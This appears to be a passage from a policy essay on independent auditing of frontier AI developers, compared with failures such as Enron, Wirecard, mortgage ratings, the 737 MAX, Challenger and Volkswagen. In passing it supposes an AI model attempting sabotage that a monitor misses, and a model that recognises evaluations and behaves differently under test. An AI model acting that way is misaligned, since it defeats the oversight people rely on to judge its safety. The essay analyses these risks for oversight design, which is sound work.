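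Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring Schellman business and shut out some competitors. The criticism is still correct about the accord, and anyone can check it against the accord's text.

Independence would be difficult to define, however. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO whose clients are all AI developers gets its whole income from that industry. METR refuses developers' money but relies on free use of their models. Almost nobody would qualify if officials read the phrase strictly, but under a loose reading Accenture might, despite its close business ties to Anthropic.

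### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an auditor of auditors, an attempt to copy the part of Sarbanes-Oxley best supported by evidence. An inspector could check whether an AI evaluator ran the tests it described, kept its records and disclosed its ties to the developer. The inspector could also repeat some tests without warning, as the engineers in Gujarat did with soot readings.

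Such a body could also regularly test evaluators on models with planted flaws, which would show how well they find problems and not just how well they document their work. The PCAOB can't do the same with auditors, because nobody can routinely plant a fraud in a real company's accounts.

Inspectors would need good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, praises the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An inspector who arrives a year later can't rerun a test on a model version the developer has since deleted. The developer would have to keep each audited version and the settings used to test it.

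The FRONTIER Act gives oversight to one official, whom the commerce secretary could replace at any time. A board funded by a levy, with members from both parties serving fixed terms, would be harder to control. The PCAOB has some of these protections, which have slowed political interference but not stopped it.

Some technology executives want the industry to organise its own checks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. Elon Musk wants developers to test one another's models, according to Rubio-Licht. This resembles the peer review that passed Andersen. Rival AI developers might be tougher on one another than rival accountants were, because they compete fiercely, but each would know that its own model would later be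 tested by the company it criticised.

### Who should choose and pay?

None of these proposals changes the arrangement that did most harm in Gujarat, where companies chose and paid their own auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still choose and pay its IVO, so the IVO would risk losing next year's contract if it displeased the developer. Sarbanes-Oxley didn't remove this conflict either, because it moved the choice of auditor from the executives to the audit committee, which still works for the company.

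There are several ways to break the link:

- Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. This is nearest to what worked in Gujarat.
- The government could pay for audits from taxes, which would remove the developers' money but tie the auditor's income to annual budget fights in Congress.
- An insurer that covers some of the harm could hire the auditor. The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed this for company accounts in 2002, because an insurer loses money if the auditor is too lenient. It would work less well for a catastrophe so large that no insurer could pay for it.

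Cost isn't a serious objection to a common fund. A demanding audit, at the third of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, might cost $5 million a year. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top group has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so the audit would add roughly 0.15 per cent to its spending. A fund could easily pay auditors enough to compete with some of the salaries developers offer.

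Assigning auditors is the harder part. A developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to people it hadn't chosen, and the body that assigns auditors could send harsh ones to companies the government disliked. A lottery among qualified auditors would prevent that targeting, but it needs several equally capable auditors.

### Too few people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full-time. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate that gathering evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If the six signatories of the accord each needed auditors to examine three threats at once, such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, the work would take up to 216 people (6 × 3 × 12), possibly most of the field.

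Strict rules on moving between AI developers and evaluators would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluation staff. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an auditor must usually wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a client. An accounting firm can tolerate this because it trains thousands of new auditors every year. Barring AI evaluators from hiring recent employees of developers would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models are built. Some people would also never take evaluation jobs if they had to wait before joining a developer afterward.

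A narrower rule would do less damage. Someone who has left Anthropic would have to wait two years before auditing Anthropic but could audit Google at once. They would first have to sell any Anthropic shares, because otherwise they could profit from a harsh report on Google. This rule would address most of the conflicts of interest that come from loyalty and money, but it wouldn't remove shared assumptions, since people who trained at different developers often think alike.

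The same staff shortage makes partner rotation difficult. If only one team at an evaluator understands a developer's systems, a new team would have to learn them from scratch. Rotation seems to have achieved little in finance, so AI evaluators could reasonably postpone it until they have more staff.

### Standards that lag, and boxes to tick

Rules for auditors change slowly. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and it didn't replace the one on confirming balances with banks until 2023. Developers can release new models every few months, so a yearly audit could miss several.

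The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by not fixing the tests in law. Each IVO would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them current, and the government would revoke its licence if its methods became obsolete. This is more flexible than a PCAOB standard, but it also lets developers compare the approved plans and pick the one most likely to suit them. Fathom, a non-profit that welcomed the bill, describes its aim as a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. Competition should improve the tests if developers want good ones, but it should make them easier if developers mainly want to pass.

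Companies learn to meet fixed standards without becoming safer. Bogen warns that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless someone sets measurement standards, makes developers fix the problems evaluators find, and decides who is responsible for what.

An earlier AI audit law, in New York City, failed in an even simpler way, by leaving employers to decide for themselves whether it covered them. Since 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gave outsiders no way to tell. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for spending and revenue are much harder to dispute. What counts as a "frontier model" also depends on the amount of computing used to train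 it, although only the developer knows that amount precisely.

### When no auditor can be spared

The Transparency Coalition points to Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But Andersen's fall also made authorities more reluctant to destroy another one. In 2005 American prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters. They settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because a conviction might have left only three large firms to audit the world's biggest companies. Likewise, after Wirecard, the German audit regulator Apas stopped EY from taking on some kinds of new client but let it keep the ones it had.

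Regulators are much freer to bar small audit firms than large ones. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm it accused of running a "sham audit mill". Hundreds of small companies had to find another auditor, and they could because many firms audit small companies.

AI is closer to the first situation. If only two or three IVOs held licences and one did bad work, revoking its licence could leave developers without an auditor. The government would then have to excuse them from the audit, delay their models or keep the bad auditor. Everyone would know this in advance, so the threat of losing a licence would do little to deter bad work.

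A regulator could more credibly threaten smaller penalties. It could bar individuals instead of the whole organisation (Apas also fined particular auditors), or make the evaluator pay for another to repeat the work. French companies with group accounts must have two audit firms, so they still have one if they lose the other. Requiring two evaluators for every AI model would be hard because there are so few, but the most dangerous models might justify it. The FRONTIER Act would at least give Congress an annual report on the state of the IVO market and how independent the IVOs are.

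### Public or private auditors?

A government could avoid much of the trouble over fees and licences by doing the audits itself. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, checking was difficult, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many companies to check and well-understood ways to check them.

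Financial auditing is a poor model for the riskiest parts of AI oversight, judging by the number of companies involved and the sensitivity of the information. Thousands of listed companies need an audit every year, too many for any government agency to do, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. Tests of whether a model can help make a weapon also produce information that shouldn't circulate among private firms.

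Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies carry out the most sensitive tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, would check developers' management and security and run standard tests through an API. This division fits the distinction between checking conduct, which accounting firms already know how to do, and investigating dangers that nobody yet understands.

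The study is seriously limited because it describes which arrangements industries have adopted but doesn't measure how well they work. The pattern could reflect history or politics rather than effectiveness. A public auditor also isn't necessarily a good one, since BaFin didn't depend on fees from Wirecard and still took the company's side.

A public auditor would also need many more people than governments now employ to audit AI developers. Stein and colleagues think a country with an AI industry as large as America's may need hundreds of audit staff, many of them technical specialists. The $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI would pay for about 280 people at $300,000 each, including their equipment. An institute of that size could take over when a private auditor lost its licence, which would make the threat of revoking a licence believable. But it would have to hire those people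 before it needed them.

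## Do other oversight failures resemble AI more closely?

Four other well-known failures involved difficulties that were absent or less clear in Enron and Wirecard, two frauds that make AI oversight look mainly like a problem of catching liars. Before 2008, credit rating agencies trusted mistaken models of risk. Boeing's regulator left much of its technical judgement to the company. Engineers and managers disagreed over thin data before the Challenger launch. Volkswagen sold cars that behaved differently when tested.

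### The mortgage ratings before 2008

In the 2000s banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided each pool into layers called tranches. Rating agencies gave the top tranche, which was repaid first, their safest rating, AAA. They gave lower tranches, which took the first losses, ratings such as BBB. Banks then pooled BBB tranches from many deals and divided them again, creating a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The agencies rated large parts of these CDOs AAA. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

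A pool of risky securities can contain a safe layer only if the securities don't all default at once. Suppose a pool holds ten securities, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if at least five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.16 per cent. If all ten always default together, the chance is 10 per cent, about 60 times higher. The top layer's rating therefore depends heavily on the correlation between defaults, which nobody can observe directly.

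*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) draws on 87 interviews, mostly with people who had worked in these markets. The agencies' ratings assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between the securities, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they move in lockstep. Around 2006, some specialists at one agency worked out the correlation from the underlying mortgages, as "a case of intellectual curiosity", and got about 0.8. They never wrote up the result, because these CDOs weren't their responsibility and they knew their method was crude.

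The agencies had also underestimated how often mortgage securities would default. In June 2006 the rating agency S&P assumed in its software that 0.488 per cent of BBB securities would default within three years. By July 2009, 56.1 per cent of the BBB securities issued from 2005 to 2007 and backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) had defaulted. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but that can't explain an error of more than a hundredfold.

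A conflict of interest explains part of this. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings, much as Enron paid Andersen. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies raised CDO ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

MacKenzie doubts that fees were the main cause of the inflated ratings. Looser standards raised the AAA share of a typical subprime deal from about 76 to 81 per cent in the two years to mid-2007, a small change compared with the errors in the default assumptions. He puts more weight on how the rating agencies divided the work. One team rated mortgage securities, and another rated the CDOs built from them, taking the first team's ratings as given. Both teams allowed for diversification, so the agencies often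 counted its benefit twice.

For similar products built from corporate debt, one team handled both layers and did examine the underlying loans. The agencies had the same reason to please clients in both cases, so this contrast supports MacKenzie's explanation. But emails that a Senate committee released in 2010 show that staff worried about market share and doubted some ratings, so the agencies weren't simply unlucky.

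Investors had once provided a separate check, because the specialists who bought BBB tranches would take early losses and so studied the loans carefully. But in 2005 and 2006, CDOs bought about 90 per cent of new BBB tranches, and the CDOs' creators earned fees only if they found enough securities to fill each deal.

AI evaluators could repeat the agencies' mistake without lying or breaking any rule. Suppose tests suggest that a model attempts sabotage in one task in 1,000, and that a monitor misses one attempt in 100. Multiplying the two gives one undetected attempt in 100,000 tasks. But if the monitor can't recognise nearly all the real attempts, the true rate of undetected attempts is close to one in 1,000. Brundage and colleagues warn of such "abstraction errors", in which people judge a whole system from one part of it. AI auditors would also have a harder job than the agencies, because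 they have no record comparable to mortgage lenders' decades of defaults.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions.

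America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. Much of the checking was done by "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who were allowed to act on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, but it also means the people checking the aircraft work for the company selling it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure".

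Boeing had evidence of the danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that four representatives knew of this result, but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules didn't require Boeing to share it. It was still uncertain how ordinary pilots would cope in a real emergency, and Boeing assumed that they would manage.

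Boeing's staff also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. In June 2013 they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing approved a more powerful version. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Official accounts differ on how far Boeing deceived the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff described a "culture of concealment" and a captured regulator. In its 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training airlines had to provide. Prosecutors put Boeing's savings on simulator training at $243.6 million. But they found that other Boeing employees had told other FAA staff about the wider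 use of MCAS, and that the misconduct wasn't pervasive. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only person to stand trial, in 2022, according to the department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

Some of the missing information was inside the FAA but hadn't reached the people who needed it. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and had only "limited involvement" (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The same panel judged that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays adequately involved (AVweb, *Review Panel*). That is plausible, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer.

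The Boeing case resembles AI more closely than Wirecard does in one important way. Officials have to rely on AI developers for technical judgement because developers understand their models far better than any government does. The European Code of Practice exempts a new model from outside evaluation if it is no riskier than an earlier one that passed, so a developer could gain from presenting a major change as a minor one, as Boeing did with MCAS.

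Even after the crashes, Boeing kept some choice over who would check it. In May 2024 prosecutors told a court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. A year later prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in a $1.1 billion deal that lets Boeing pick its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected a challenge by the victims' families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), holding that it had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public. It later refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

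### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast was below freezing. Their evidence was thin, because although the coldest flight had suffered the worst leak of soot past the O-rings, a flight at 75°F (24°C) had leaked too. NASA managers challenged the recommendation sharply. Thiokol's managers then conferred without NASA on the line, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

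The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. The presidential commission added the flights without damage and found a much clearer pattern. Only three of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above had shown damage, but all four colder flights had. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data available before the launch to estimate at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F. They had to extrapolate more than 20 degrees below any earlier flight, so a careful analyst could still have disputed the estimate.

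The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch followed NASA's rules, but that those rules and the agency's habits had become dangerous. In her account, managers didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen O-ring damage, studied it and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made a little more damage seem normal, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

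Critics think Vaughan lets the managers off too lightly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that her explanation mistakes an exercise of power for culture, because managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who objected. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch approval, also blamed particular managers in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). He complained that they had made the engineers prove the launch was unsafe, when NASA normally demanded proof that it was safe.

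Vaughan explains why NASA was still flying with a joint it knew to be faulty, but her critics better explain why the engineers lost the argument the night before Challenger's launch. Vaughan's account gained support in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of treating damage from falling foam as routine.

An outside safety panel had existed since the late 1960s, but its part-time members relied on NASA for information and didn't warn about the O-rings. A panel that learned of the problem would still have had to judge how much risk it posed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

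Of the four cases, this one most resembles the disagreements between METR and Anthropic, in which both sides can see much of the same evidence and nobody needs to be lying. A developer could also normalize incidents. It might find a small one, explain it, release a more capable model and grow used to incidents that would once have stopped a release. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a developer from one that was properly learning from experience.

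### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. During a test, the car cut its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

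Volkswagen's engineers knew that its diesel cars polluted more on the road than in official tests, because they had designed the software to make this happen. The company deceived both regulators and buyers. The regulators were competent, and the pollution was easy to measure, but carmakers knew exactly what the test involved. Scientists at the European Commission's research centre had reported by 2011 that many diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Regulators were slow to act. The gap also had innocent explanations, since drivers accelerate harder and climb more hills than the test required.

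The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads in 2013. It expected to show that cleaner cars were possible. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW result made it harder to blame road conditions. Volkswagen still offered technical excuses for more than a year, and admitted cheating in September 2015 only after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

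This clearly resembles an AI model that recognises a test, but a model could learn to do so in training without anyone planning it. The researchers also had a portable instrument and a legal limit to compare its readings with, and AI evaluators have no equivalent of either.

### Six failures compared

| Case | Did anyone intend to deceive? | Could outsiders measure the problem? | Did the watchdog have the expertise? | Was the harm reversible? |
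|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Yes | Partly; much depended on forecasts | Yes | Partly, through settlements |
| Wirecard | Yes | Yes, by asking a bank | Yes | Very little |
| Mortgage ratings | Mostly not, though some staff had doubts | Poorly, until house prices fell | Yes, but split between teams | Partly, at great public cost |
| 737 MAX | Yes, but how widely is disputed | Yes, in a simulator | Partly; the FAA relied on Boeing | Not the deaths; Boeing could fix the aircraft |
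| Challenger | No, though managers withheld the dispute | Poorly, with 24 earlier flights | Partly; the outside panel relied on NASA | Not the deaths; NASA could fix the joint |
| Volkswagen | Yes | Yes, on the road | Yes, but it used a predictable test | Not the pollution; Volkswagen could recall cars |

No case in the table matches AI in every respect. A false statement about whether a developer ran a test resembles Wirecard, and a dispute about how a new model will behave is closer to Challenger. An overseer who had prepared only for cases like Wirecard would look for forged evidence and might miss an honest error, while one who had studied only Challenger might trust a developer that was lying.

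Comparing several cases also shows which causes aren't necessary for oversight to fail. The FAA, like BaFin, failed even though it had no client to please. Nobody had falsified the O-ring data, so punishing fraud wouldn't have saved the Challenger crew. Volkswagen fooled regulators who had an exact legal limit and the right instruments. People who study only Enron could easily conclude that paying auditors differently would solve most of the problem.

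### Choosing a comparison to suit the conclusion

Anyone can pick a failure that supports what they already believe. Supporters of surprise inspections can cite Volkswagen, those who want engineers to have a veto can cite Challenger, and opponents of strict rules can cite nuclear power, where many people blame tighter regulation for part of the rise in costs. Even a single case can support opposing views. The 737 MAX might show that the FAA should have kept more of the certification work, or that even an experienced regulator can't keep up with a manufacturer.

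Adding more cases doesn't remove this problem, since an author can choose six as selectively as one. This section includes these four because each shares a particular difficulty with AI, and a different list of difficulties would have led to different cases. All six cases are also failures, so they can't show how often the same arrangements work.

A better method is to set the rule for choosing cases before looking at what they show. Stein and colleagues did something close to this in their study of nine auditing systems. They started with sectors that governments class as critical infrastructure, kept those that were innovating especially fast, judged by patent counts, and took a typical product from each. This brought in systems with no famous scandal. Stein and colleagues still chose these criteria themselves, but readers can see that choice and argue with it.

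Researchers could also test each comparison by checking its predictions. If AI evaluators resemble the rating agencies, those facing lenient competitors should give more favourable verdicts. If developers resemble Boeing, they should often describe new models as minor variations when that would spare them an evaluation. A comparison whose predictions repeatedly failed would deserve less weight.

### What none of the cases captures

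All six cases involved things that changed slowly compared with AI. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, and the FAA certified it in 2017 as the twelfth variation on an aircraft from 1967. An AI developer can replace its main model within months. NASA's 24 flights were a short record, but they all used much the same machine. An evaluator may have no record for a new model, and the previous model's good behaviour may be weak evidence of how a much more capable one will behave.

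In each of the six cases, someone also had some of the evidence beforehand, so an inquiry could later ask why nobody acted. Sherron Watkins knew about Enron's Raptors, curious specialists had calculated a correlation of 0.8, and a test pilot had struggled with MCAS for ten seconds. Inquiries look for people who had evidence, so the cases probably make disasters seem more foreseeable than they were. If an AI has an ability that no test has revealed, there may be nobody who had evidence of it beforehand.

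The authorities could also halt operations while they learned what had gone wrong. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months after losing Challenger. A government can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In the worst outcomes that some AI researchers fear, such as human extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. The reforms in these six cases all came after the harm, so they offer little guidance on overseeing a technology whose first major failure might leave no chance for reform.
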